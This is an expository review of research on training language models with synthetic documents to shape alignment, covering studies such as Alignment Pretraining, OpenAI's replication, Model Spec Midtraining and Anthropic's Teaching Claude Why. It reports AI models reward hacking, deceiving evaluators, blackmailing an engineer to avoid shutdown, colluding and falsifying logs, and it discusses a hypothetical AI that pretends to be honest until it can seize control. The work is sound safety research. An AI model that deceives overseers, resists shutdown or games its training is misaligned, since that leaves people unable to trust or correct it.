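If documents can influence later learning, a developer might use them to protect a model against harmful lessons. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this on a known problem with reward hacking. Models that learn to reward hack during reinforcement learning can become broadly misaligned and begin, for instance, to deceive people or undermine oversight. Telling the model in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable prevents this, apparently because the model no longer treats hacking as a sign of bad character.

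Jose and Stastny tried to achieve the same effect with about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) explaining that reward hacking helps developers find weaknesses. Llama 3.3 70B then described hacking favorably, defended this view in debates and approved of its own hacks, so by the usual tests it believed the documents.

They then trained it on coding problems with faulty tests until it hacked almost every time. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never read the documents. The instruction in the prompt, by contrast, kept misalignment about as low as in models that never learned to hack.

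Documents did work when they created a new association. Models trained on documents that linked reward hacking to certain ethical positions adopted those positions once they had learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a link between two ideas but are poor at breaking an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. This conclusion rests on one model and a few sets of documents, but it weakens the case for relying on belief tests, because a model can pass them all and still learn from later training as if it lacked the belief.

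### Documents that describe bad conduct to reject it

A developer might try to teach honesty through cautionary tales in which an AI hides a failed test and the narrator condemns it. Suppose such a story is 500 tokens long and 20 of those tokens are the condemnation. Next-token prediction gives no special weight to the condemnation, so the other 96 percent of the tokens train the model to predict a story about an AI that hides its failures.

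There is some evidence that models often miss the rejection. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne et al., 2026) reports that models fail to learn that a described claim is false. LessWrong forum user gabeorosan followed up with small fine-tuning experiments. Stating plainly that the document was false had little effect on the models' belief in it, but attributing the text to a known fiction author or having a credible expert dispute it clearly reduced that belief. These results are informal but plausible, since ordinary text contains many novels and expert rebuttals but few documents that begin with a statement that they are false.

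Berglund and colleagues also found that models can learn to discount a source. They attributed conflicting descriptions of chatbots to two invented news outlets and included other text that agreed with one outlet 75 percent of the time. For new chatbots, the model repeated that outlet's description in 92 percent of cases. The experiment tested only recall, but it suggests that a model needs evidence elsewhere in the data that a text is unreliable before it will discount it.

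The documents about an honest Claude show how a rejected idea can still influence behavior. They reduced reward hacking but more than quadrupled the largest model's reasoning about reward. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to documents arguing that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward. The model learned the recommended conduct along with a motive the developer would not want.

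Training on text about harmful conduct doesn't always make a model behave worse. When Maini and colleagues rewrote unsafe web pages as lessons about their dangers, models complied with fewer harmful requests. Much of the text in those lessons explained the reasons for caution, whereas a cautionary tale may be almost entirely about the misdeed. For Alder, the safer document describes an assistant that finds a failed test and reports it. If a story needs an AI that hides the failure, the consequences and the better choice should take up much of the text, not just its last sentence.

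## Placing documents about well-behaved AI in pretraining

Ordinary pretraining text contains many unflattering descriptions of how AI systems behave. Machines in novels and films turn on their makers, and research papers and blog posts explain in detail how a future system might deceive its developers or resist shutdown. A model trained on this text learns to predict that an AI will behave this way. After post-training teaches it to answer as an AI assistant, it might act the way it predicts an AI would.

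This hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment. (A misaligned system acts against what its developers and users want, for example by deceiving them or seeking power.) In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, TurnTrout (2025), the pen name of Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner, argued that text predicting bad goals in powerful AI could make models more likely to adopt such goals. Turner suggested testing the idea and then either removing such text or adding more text about AI that behaves well. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner still calls the hypothesis "pretty hypothetical".

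If the hypothesis is right, a developer could also use the effect deliberately by adding pretraining documents that show AI systems behaving well when safety is at stake.

### Four versions of one model

*Alignment Pretraining* compares four models trained from scratch on different text about AI. Each has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model trained on the ordinary text, and another on the same text with most mentions of AI removed. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the tokens in both pretraining and midtraining. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

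The researchers used a list of terms to find and remove text about AI. Some terms, such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models", were enough on their own, while others counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "dangerous". The researchers tuned the list until it caught all 230 of their hand-labeled examples of AI or other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people. The list removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining text, including a good deal that had little to do with AI, such as a podcast transcript that advertised a networking course and speculated about war between humans and an equally intelligent species. They replaced the removed text with repeats of the remaining text.

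To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators. The bad option always offers the AI some advantage, such as more resources or protection from shutdown. The researchers asked each question in eight formats, with the options in both orders.

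Claude drew 2,671 of the questions from blog posts, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook. For each question in the first group, language models wrote thousands of news articles, lecture transcripts, research papers, film summaries and other texts in which an AI faces a similar choice. Each document describes what the AI does and why it rejects the alternative. The researchers generated no synthetic documents for the textbook questions, so these test whether the effect spreads to other scenarios.

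### What the added documents changed

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, in percent. Each post-trained model was instructed to be a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Text about AI in training | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
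| Ordinary amount | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Mostly removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

In the base models, adding examples of well-behaved AI cut misaligned choices on the article questions from 45 to 9 percent, while filtering out bad examples cut them only to 31 percent. Adding good examples helped just as much on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents.

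The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model guessing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the rise from 45 to 51 percent could simply mean that the model's choices became closer to random. The rate did not rise on the textbook questions.

Post-training consisted of two passes over about 2.15 million example conversations, followed by preference training on some 270,000 pairs of answers. It narrowed the differences between the models but did not erase them. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with alignment documents chose the misaligned action in 13 percent of cases, compared with 35 percent for the ordinary model. The 13 percent figure is slightly worse than before post-training. The researchers suspect this is because the safety examples in post-training were mostly about toxic text and dangerous requests, not AI systems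 that deceive or seek power.

The model trained on text about misaligned AI ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that bad behavior is easier to train out of a model that has learned a lot about it. That would fit Li, Chen and colleagues' finding that models trained on some toxic text were easier to steer away from toxicity.

The researchers also tested OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters, which was trained without these documents. With the same instruction, it chose the misaligned action in 7.7 percent of article questions and 3.7 percent of textbook questions, slightly less often than the model with alignment documents. A developer can evidently reach a good score on this test without such documents, but we can't tell what produced OLMo-2's low rate, because it was more capable on most standard tests and had different training data throughout. The questions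 are also easy for a strong model. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1 percent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 percent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

#### The effect on general ability

Average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 49 percent in the ordinary model to 45 percent in the model trained with alignment documents. Scores fell from 85 to 74 percent on easy science questions and from 66 to 55 percent on everyday physical reasoning, but only from 53 to 51 percent on broad factual knowledge.

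The researchers call this loss minimal, though a developer competing on such tests might disagree. Some of the loss could be chance variation between training runs, because they trained only one model of each kind, each taking about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. The web text had also been selected to help models score well on several of these tests, so replacing any of it might lower the scores.

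#### Does filtering add anything?

The researchers also combined filtering with alignment documents. The base model's rate on the article questions was 4.2 percent with filtering and 9.2 percent without it. After post-training, the two models were close, at 7.3 and 9.3 percent. When the documents came only at the very end of training, the filtered model did slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

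Filtering may also remove knowledge that a model needs. A model that has never read about reward hacking may be less likely to try it, but it can still discover reward hacking during reinforcement learning, and it would not have read why developers object to it. Such a model would also be less helpful with safety research. The alignment documents avoid this problem because many of them describe the tempting option and explain why the AI turns it down.

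### The same documents near the end of training

Adding documents throughout pretraining is expensive to get wrong, since a developer who wants to change them has to start again. The researchers therefore tried two cheaper plans, both with about 500 million synthetic tokens. In one, the documents appeared only during midtraining. In the other, the finished base model trained on another billion tokens, half of them from alignment documents and half replay data (ordinary text that helps the model keep what it knows). The last three columns show the percentage of misaligned choices on the article questions:

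| When the documents appeared | Synthetic tokens | Share of that stage | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 1 percent | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 1 percent | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Extra stage at the end | 0.5 billion | 50 percent | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |

Concentrating 500 million tokens of these documents at the end of pretraining worked nearly as well, measured after post-training, as spreading eleven times as many tokens throughout. It worked better when measured in the base model. This resembles the *Hubble* results, in which late copies of a passage had a stronger effect on the model than copies spread over the whole run.

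The two late plans used the same amount of synthetic text, about 0.09 percent of all tokens in both, but had different results, so the number of documents can't be the whole explanation. The extra stage packed the documents into about 240 training steps, while midtraining spread them over about 12,000. The extra stage also came later. Either difference could explain why its effect survived post-training better, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

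Late placement also strengthened the effect of bad examples. When documents about misaligned AI appeared only in the extra stage, the base model chose the misaligned action 74 percent of the time, well above chance. After post-training, with the usual instruction, it still did so 43 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the model that had read such documents throughout. These results are the clearest signs of self-fulfilling misalignment in the study. They also mean that whether bad examples made the finished assistant better or worse depended on when they appeared.

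The model trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining became much less misaligned in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of such documents stayed the same. The researchers have no good explanation for this. Midtraining also introduced multiple-choice questions, which taught the models the test format, so it is hard to know how much of any early change came from that.

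### How many documents per scenario?

The researchers generated an average of 2,815 alignment documents for each article question, or about 7.5 million in total. The model that was given these documents throughout training would have seen each one about once, since it saw 5.5 billion tokens of them, which is roughly the size of the whole set.

We can estimate the number for the late plans from the average length of a document. The full collection of good and bad examples has 14.9 million documents and about 11 billion tokens, or some 740 tokens per document. OpenAI later used a part of the collection in which documents averaged about 1,480 tokens. At these lengths, 500 million tokens come to between 340,000 and 680,000 documents. This gives the following estimates:

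| Plan | Documents in total | Documents per article question |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | about 7.5 million | about 2,800 |
| Midtraining only, or extra stage at the end | 340,000 to 680,000 | 130 to 250 |

Counting documents per scenario gives a misleadingly small number, 130 to 250, because the scenarios overlap. Hundreds of the questions concern deception or the avoidance of oversight, and a document written for one of them probably helps with the others. The models improved just as much on the textbook questions, which had no documents written for them. If the target is a general preference for the cooperative option, all of the documents count towards it. The smallest plan then took at least 340,000 documents, more than a thousand times the 250 that instilled a cued response in the poisoning experiments.

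The researchers conclude that much less data might have the same effect, because misalignment rates usually approached their final level fairly early in midtraining. They measured the rates every 8.4 billion tokens, about 84 million of which were synthetic. By the same estimate, those synthetic tokens amount to 20 to 40 documents per question. The researchers leave open whether a fixed amount is enough for larger models.

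The main reason to want a small number of documents is that people can check them. A small team could read a few thousand documents but not 7.5 million, and unread documents may contain motives or excuses that the developer would not want a model to learn. Cost matters less, since the researchers paid about $500 to generate a billion tokens. At that price, even a 1 percent share of a ten-trillion-token corpus would cost about $50,000, a trivial sum next to the cost of such a training run.

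#### Stories about good AI

The kind of document mattered more than the number of tokens. In a separate comparison, the researchers added fiction to midtraining. One set contained 5,219 classic stories, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a loyal AI companion. It totaled 881 million tokens, more than the targeted documents in either late plan. Another set contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a newly invented token, so the model had no earlier associations with it.

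Both sets worked much less well than the targeted documents. The second set helped somewhat when the prompt told the model that it was this character. The researchers point out that most of a novel is plot and scenery, and that examples of kindness in everyday situations may not teach a small model what to do when it could escape oversight. They also acknowledge that the targeted documents may have worked better mainly because they resembled the test, in which case any estimate of how many documents are needed applies only to the tested dilemmas.

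#### A test with 3,000 documents

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on a far smaller set of about 3,000 documents, or roughly 5 million tokens. They wanted the model to consider animal welfare, which ordinary safety training hardly covers. A language model wrote the documents from a template that combined 50 institutions, 40 subject areas and eight document types. The documents presented animal welfare as something that competent institutions consider, and stated that helpful and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for other beings, but they never told the reader to care about animals.

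The models answered 26 questions about subjects such as farming, wildlife and fictional species, and another model judged whether the answers showed compassionate reasoning. The model trained on documents scored 77 percent, and one trained on example conversations with compassionate answers scored 40 percent. The comparison favors the documents, because only the answers in the conversations, about 190,000 tokens, counted for training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also report that the effect extended to compassion for humans, which the documents did not discuss.

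The advantage disappeared after the model trained on 5,000 ordinary instruction examples that had nothing to do with animals. This is a tiny amount of post-training, less than a four-hundredth of the conversations in *Alignment Pretraining*. A few thousand documents were thus enough to change how the model answered open questions, but not enough to make the change last. The experiment doesn't establish whether more documents would have lasted longer, since Brazilek and Tidmarsh did not vary the two amounts together. (For teaching rules instead of general good conduct, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, varied the amount from 1 million to 1 billion tokens.)

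### How far the effect reached

In one of several additional checks in *Alignment Pretraining*, the post-trained models were trained further on 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions. Each model's misalignment rate stayed roughly the same, so the effect of the pretraining documents lasted through both post-training and this further training.

Alignment documents had a more limited effect on answers to personality questions. Base models trained on the documents gave fewer answers typical of manipulative or callous people, but post-training removed most of the difference. Ordinary traits such as openness and agreeableness changed little at any stage. The models apparently learned about high-stakes choices from the documents without acquiring a different character overall.

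The documents also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad advice begins to behave badly in general. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports made all four models broadly misaligned. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model trained on millions of documents about well-behaved AI recommended absolute censorship. This is a serious limit for developers, because a good starting point was supposed to guard against mistakes in post-training data, among other things.

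### OpenAI's replication

All the main results in *Alignment Pretraining* come from two-choice questions. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used the same documents but tested behavior in more realistic settings.

After ordinary pretraining, the researchers made copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 alignment documents (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of documents about misaligned AI. They gave a third copy none of this training. If the documents were spread evenly over the article questions, each question had about 86 of them.

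The researchers then trained all three copies to reason at length before answering, using example answers and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other questions with checkable answers. They left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the documents' effect. The three finished models were equally capable.

#### Questions, conversations and agent tasks

On the two-choice questions, the model trained on alignment documents did best and the one trained on documents about misaligned AI did worst, as expected. All three models chose the aligned action more often than in the original study, and the differences between them were smaller. The differences were smaller still on the textbook questions, which are slightly less similar to the documents.

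The models did not keep this order in conversations. OpenAI used seven tests, including one for compliance with the company's rules for model behavior and one for deception in real ChatGPT conversations. On five, it made little difference whether the documents had shown good or bad AI. The model with good examples behaved better on a test in which it could blackmail a person who planned to replace it, while the model with bad examples behaved better on a set of difficult tradeoffs involving human well-being. On every test, both did at least as well as the model trained without either set of documents.

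In the last set of tests, the models carried out tasks as agents. In some tasks, a model could secretly break rules or underperform on purpose. Others were coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The model trained on alignment documents did best on tests of collusion with other agents and falsified logs, but worst on one that involved checking long documents. On average, the three models did not differ significantly.

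A related study described by the University of Oxford found a similar mix of lasting and temporary effects. During midtraining, its models were trained on documents about a constitution, a set of principles for AI behavior. They did better than a control model on familiar and new safety questions and were less likely to blackmail. Other advantages faded, particularly when the models faced pressure or conflicting values. Blackmail is the only realistic test on which good examples helped in both studies, though one shared result could easily be due to chance.

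#### Why bad examples might help

OpenAI's researchers say they have no good explanation for why documents about misaligned AI sometimes led to better behavior. They suggest that both kinds of document may make the subject more salient. A model trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems facing temptation may recognize such a situation more easily, whether or not the AI in the document gave in. Reinforcement learning could then teach it good behavior from fewer examples. This would explain why both sets of documents helped in conversations, and it fits the surprising improvement after post-training in *Alignment Pretraining*.

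A less encouraging possibility is that the documents make a model better at noticing safety tests, which would let it behave well only during them. The researchers did not measure how often their models suspected they were being tested. They also caution that 340 million tokens may have been too few, that the documents might need to come earlier, and that other kinds of text could work better, such as demonstrations of good behavior or explanations of a model's principles. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) pursue the last idea in *Model Spec Midtraining*.

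### Do the two studies disagree?

They agree on the only test they share. In both, alignment documents led to fewer misaligned choices on two-choice questions, including questions without matching documents. The disagreement is about how much this means, and several differences between the experiments bear on it:

| | *Alignment Pretraining* | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
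| Alignment documents | 0.5 to 5.5 billion tokens | 340 million tokens |
| Placement | Throughout pretraining, in midtraining or just after it | After pretraining, without other text mixed in |
| Later training | Example conversations and preference training, with some safety data | Example answers and reinforcement learning for reasoning, without safety data |
| Tests of behavior | Two-choice questions | Two-choice questions, conversations and agent tasks |

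The format of the test is probably the most important difference. A two-choice question states the dilemma, describes both actions, and often makes clear which one the developers would prefer. An agent has to notice the dilemma by itself while working on something else. Like the questions, each document sets out a choice and explains it. A model could learn from the documents which option a good AI picks without becoming any more likely to notice when it has such a choice.

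The smaller number of tokens explains less. An extra 500 million tokens were enough for a large effect in *Alignment Pretraining*, and OpenAI used two thirds as many. More documents might have widened the gap on the two-choice questions. But *Alignment Pretraining* did not include agent tasks, so it offers no evidence that even 5.5 billion tokens would change an agent's behavior.

Later training could matter more than the documents. All of OpenAI's models improved on most of the conversation tests as reinforcement learning went on, and the researchers found that this training had the larger effect on behavior. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* had no reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's models had no safety training, which alignment documents are supposed to help with. A model trained on the documents might begin safety training closer to the intended behavior and therefore learn it faster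 or more thoroughly. Neither study tested this with realistic tasks.

Differences in model size and capability also limit the comparison. A small model may have learned only roughly how an AI assistant should act, so the documents fill a gap. A stronger model has already learned this clearly, and OpenAI's model did well on the two-choice questions even without the documents, which left less for them to improve. This could also mean that the required number of documents doesn't rise with model size, and that improving the more capable model takes something other than more examples of the same kind.

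The evidence so far suggests that hundreds of thousands of documents can change which action a model picks from a list of options, and that this change can survive ordinary post-training. There is little evidence that these documents make an agent more trustworthy. Hu and colleagues' documents about an honest Claude reduced reward hacking only slightly.

### Situations that no document covers

Some critics doubt that documents of this kind could ever constrain a system far more capable than today's. Their argument, which comes from online discussions of the method, treats training as a way of weighing hypotheses about how the AI in the text will act. Suppose a model considers two kinds of AI. One is honest. The other pretends to be honest until it is sure that it can take control. By Bayes' rule, reading the documents changes the odds between them as follows:

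odds after reading = odds before reading × P(documents | honest) / P(documents | pretending)

If both kinds of AI would act identically in every situation the documents describe, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, however many documents the model is trained on. The situations that matter most are also the hardest to include. The critics give the example of a convincing argument that the method doesn't work. Developers who had such an argument would not be using the method, so their documents can't show how a good AI responds to it, but a very capable system might find the argument by itself.

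One reply is that documents can describe situations in which the two kinds of AI would differ. They can show systems that have operated for years, with many chances to seize control, and have taken none of them. Stories are helpful here because a writer who hides a danger in the first chapter normally reveals it by the end. If a pretending AI would give itself away in a fraction *h* of the documents, then reading *n* of them multiplies the odds of pretense by

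(1 − h)ⁿ

If *h* is 1 percent, 500 documents make pretense about 150 times less likely. If *h* is one in a million, 500 documents change almost nothing, but 7.5 million make pretense about 1,800 times less likely. This is a reason to use many more documents, at least if each is independent evidence. But if the AI would reveal itself only in situations that no document depicts, *h* is zero and the number of documents makes no difference.

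Defenders of the method also reply that the documents only have to work early, while the model is still too limited to pretend, and don't have to constrain a superhuman system directly. Post-training then starts from a model that already leans towards good behavior, and is less likely to strengthen a deceptive tendency by accident. This goal is more realistic, but the early advantage must last through a lot of reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's results are not encouraging on that point.

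The objection is sound if training works like Bayes' rule and the two kinds of AI are indistinguishable in the data. But training only approximates Bayes' rule. Models don't store a list of hypotheses with exact odds, and they often extend simple patterns to new situations, as they did with the textbook questions. Nobody knows which pattern a far more capable model would extend. The objection also applies to every other method that trains a model on examples, including post-training, so it gives little reason to prefer those methods to alignment documents.

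Self-fulfilling stories may not be the main source of danger. More power and resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system could conclude that it should seek them without having read any stories about rebellious machines. If so, changing the stories would remove bad behavior that models copy from text but leave behavior they work out for themselves. Experiments on models with 6.9 billion parameters can't settle this, because models that small can't carry out such plans.

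Capable models might also recognize the documents as artificial, conclude that their developers tried to mislead them, and become less trusting or less honest. This is speculation. Slocum and colleagues found that the realism of synthetic documents made little difference to whether a model believed them, but their models were far less capable than the ones this worry concerns. Developers could avoid most of the problem by labeling the documents as synthetic and explaining their purpose in the text. This would be easy to test, since it requires only a second version of the same documents.

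## Teaching a model its principles before showing it examples

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune an assistant on demonstrations. A demonstration shows what an assistant does but often doesn't show why. Suppose Alder tells a user that a test has failed. It may value honesty, it may expect the user to find out anyway, or it may have learned that graders reward admitting errors. These motives lead to different answers only in situations that the demonstrations don't cover, such as a failure that nobody else would notice.

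Documents could help by teaching the model the reason for a behavior before fine-tuning begins. OpenAI already writes down such reasons in its Model Spec, as does Anthropic in its constitution for Claude. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li and colleagues generated synthetic documents about such texts and trained models on them before training on demonstrations.

### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

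The simplest experiment used conversations in which an assistant states which cheeses it prefers, such as cream cheese over Brie. An assistant with these preferences might favor affordable things in general, favor American things in general, or only have opinions about cheese.

Li and colleagues wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, one deriving them from a belief in affordability and the other from support for America. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about the first spec and another on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that had read the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

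Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of why this could work, as it did with the honest AI and the one that only pretends. Both motives predict the same cheese choices, so no number of cheese conversations can determine which one the model learns. The documents change the odds between the motives before the model trains on those conversations.

### Fewer demonstrations for the same behavior

In a more realistic test, the model worked as a company's email agent. It learned from messages that the company might replace it, and it could try to prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. The demonstrations were short conversations without tools, so the model had to apply what it had learned in a very different situation. The spec behind the documents explained how fear of shutdown can distort judgment and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies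 the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

The table shows how often the agents took a harmful action, in percent:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68 | 54 |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5 | 7 |

Documents without demonstrations did not come close to the combined result either.

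Li and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same performance. Qwen3 needed 60 times fewer when the demonstrations contained only answers and 10 times fewer when they also contained reasoning. Given the tested range, the factor of 60 must mean that about 1,300 demonstrations with the documents did as well as nearly 80,000 without them.

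The advantage disappeared for Qwen3 at the largest number of demonstrations with reasoning, where both versions almost never misbehaved. A harder test might have shown a difference between them. Each point on these curves comes from one training run. Because the amount of text never changed, we can't tell whether 4 million tokens of documents would have worked as well as 41 million.

The content of the spec also mattered. With a spec that only listed five rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful act in 20 percent of cases. Breaking the five rules into many narrower rules reduced this to 12 percent. A spec of the same length that explained the values behind the rules reduced it to 2 percent.

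### Anthropic's experience with Claude

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic trained its own models on similar documents. In fictional tests, the Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. Nearly all of their safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, and the researchers concluded that in agent tasks the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them to expect of an AI. One sign was that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

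The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which an assistant resists temptations much like those in the tests. This reduced the rate of harmful actions only from 22 to 15 percent. The rate fell to 3 percent when the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, and to about 1 percent with 85 million tokens of such transcripts.

Another set did equally well with just 3 million tokens. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The assistant itself faces no temptation, so the set looks much less like the tests. The set's quality depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the model took harmful actions in 19 percent of cases. The number of demonstrations therefore means little unless we also know how well they explain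 the behavior they show.

A large set of documents about the constitution, combined with fictional stories about admirable AI systems, also reduced blackmail, from 65 to 19 percent. About 12,000 of the stories (30 million tokens) portrayed characters who set healthy boundaries and stay calm in difficult conversations. Adding these to the other documents reduced blackmail and other harmful actions by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although the stories were not about blackmail. The researchers don't know whether the psychological themes were necessary or whether any stories about a kind AI would have had the same effect.

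#### Persistence through reinforcement learning

To test whether the improvement lasts, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only ordinary fine-tuning. The other three first trained on constitution documents, then on ordinary examples, examples of harmless behavior, or answers to questions about the model's values. The researchers then trained all four with reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behavior. The versions trained on documents still behaved better than the one without them, and their behavior improved further.

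This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically erase what documents teach, although the rewards favored the same behavior as the documents. OpenAI used reinforcement learning without safety tasks, and most differences between its models did not show up in realistic tests. The effect in *Alignment Pretraining* survived post-training that included some safety data, but the effect Brazilek and Tidmarsh found disappeared after training on a few thousand unrelated conversations. Later training that supports the documents may make their effects last.

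Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model's score on facts about the constitution correlated closely with its score on the blackmail test, so the models had learned more than how to recite the text. Yet the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think. Even Claude Opus 4.5, which went through the full production training, showed this difference. The equivalent for Alder would be a model that knows Alder's policy well but only partly regards itself as Alder.

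### Gemini could name its traits before it showed them

A team at Google DeepMind tried the method on Gemini 3 Flash in 2026 and had more trouble. They wrote a short list of desirable traits, generated documents about a Gemini with these traits, and added conversations where the assistant shows them. They deliberately made the tests unlike the training data. In one, the model plays a therapist whose client presses it to confirm a delusion. In another, an auditing model spends five turns trying to make Gemini violate a trait.

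The conversations improved behavior on every safety test, sometimes only mildly. The documents helped on most tests and often added to the effect of the conversations. But early versions of the documents taught the model to name the traits when asked about important values without reliably changing how it behaved in conversation, a problem that developers would have missed if they had tested only recall.

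For many weeks, the team got no positive result from midtraining, and the model often lost general ability. Starting from a model without post-training seemed to help, as did planning each document around which trait it shows, what Gemini does because of that trait, and why that action expresses it. The best results came from a longer description of the traits that also explained how to weigh them against each other and when not to follow them. The team changed many of these things together, so it is uncertain how much each one contributed.

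A set of examples can also teach something that no single example was meant to teach. In many of the conversations, the assistant asked for clarification when a request was vague. Each example was reasonable by itself, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The set contained too few cases in which asking would be wrong. More examples of the same kind would not have fixed this.

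### Two motives for assigning a ship's crew

The three projects above mostly tested whether documents help when the later demonstrations fit them, but Baines and colleagues tested what happens when a few demonstrations don't. They invented a world of sea trade in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to voyages. The dispatcher sees each crew's skills, work record and asking price.

The dispatcher can follow either of two motives. The first is to obey a charter, which requires a crew to be skilled enough, have any specialty needed for the voyage, and have made fewer than three voyages that week. The charter gives the job to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, regardless of price, and has further rules for ties. The second motive is to maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

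In an invented example, two crews qualify. The first has made four voyages this year and the second nine. If the first asks for 500 coins and the second for 600, following the charter and seeking profit both lead to choosing the first crew. If the first asks for 900 instead, following the charter still leads to choosing it, but choosing the second would be more profitable.

The researchers trained models on documents about dispatchers with one of the two motives, mixed with an equal amount of replay data. They trained control models only on unrelated text. They then taught all the models to follow instructions and trained them on 8,192 demonstrations in which a dispatcher with either motive would choose the same crew. In the final test, dispatchers with different motives would choose different crews.

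The method worked well on GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, with 190 million tokens of documents. The model trained on documents about the charter followed it in 90 percent of cases, and the one trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew in 92 percent. The control model followed the charter in 37 percent.

#### What 164 contrary demonstrations did

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations, or 2 percent, with cases in which the dispatcher violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. Rule-following fell from 90 to 13 percent. In the reverse experiment, after 164 demonstrations that favored the charter, the profit-minded model chose the cheapest crew 46 percent of the time, down from 92 percent.

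The imbalance is striking. If the documents averaged 1,000 tokens, there were about 190,000 of them, and the answer in each demonstration was a single line naming a crew. But Bayes' rule suggests why so few examples could be enough. The other 8,028 demonstrations fit both motives and leave the odds unchanged, so the 164 contrary ones are the only demonstrations that distinguish between them. If each multiplies the odds by the same factor *r*, then

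odds after = odds before × r¹⁶⁴

The model's charter choices fell from 90 to 13 percent, and its cheapest choices rose from 7 to 82 percent. The odds in favor of the charter fell by a factor of about 81, which requires each contrary demonstration to lower them by only 2.6 percent. This is a rough picture that treats the model's choices as its beliefs about the right motive. In the control model, the same demonstrations lowered the odds by a factor of about 12.

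In conversation, the two charter models were almost indistinguishable. They recalled the charter's rules equally well, mentioned them without being asked equally often, and were about equally likely to favor rules over profit in everyday dilemmas. Only the assignment task revealed the difference. This gap is more worrying than the one in Gemini because the model had followed its stated principle until a few demonstrations changed its behavior, and asking it about the principle would not have revealed the change.

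As the crew the charter favored became more expensive, the model without contrary demonstrations kept following the charter, while the model with them followed it less and less.

#### More documents or a few clear demonstrations

Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1 million to 1 billion tokens of documents. The table shows how often the models followed the charter, in percent. The control models trained on the same amount of unrelated text.

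| Model | Tokens of documents | Control | Charter documents | Charter documents and 164 contrary demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 50 million | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 million | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5 million | 29 | 39 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 19 million | 18 | 49 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 22 | 65 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 million | 40 | 48 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19 million | 32 | 46 | 6 |
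| Gemma 3 27B | 50 million | 26 | 62 | 8 |
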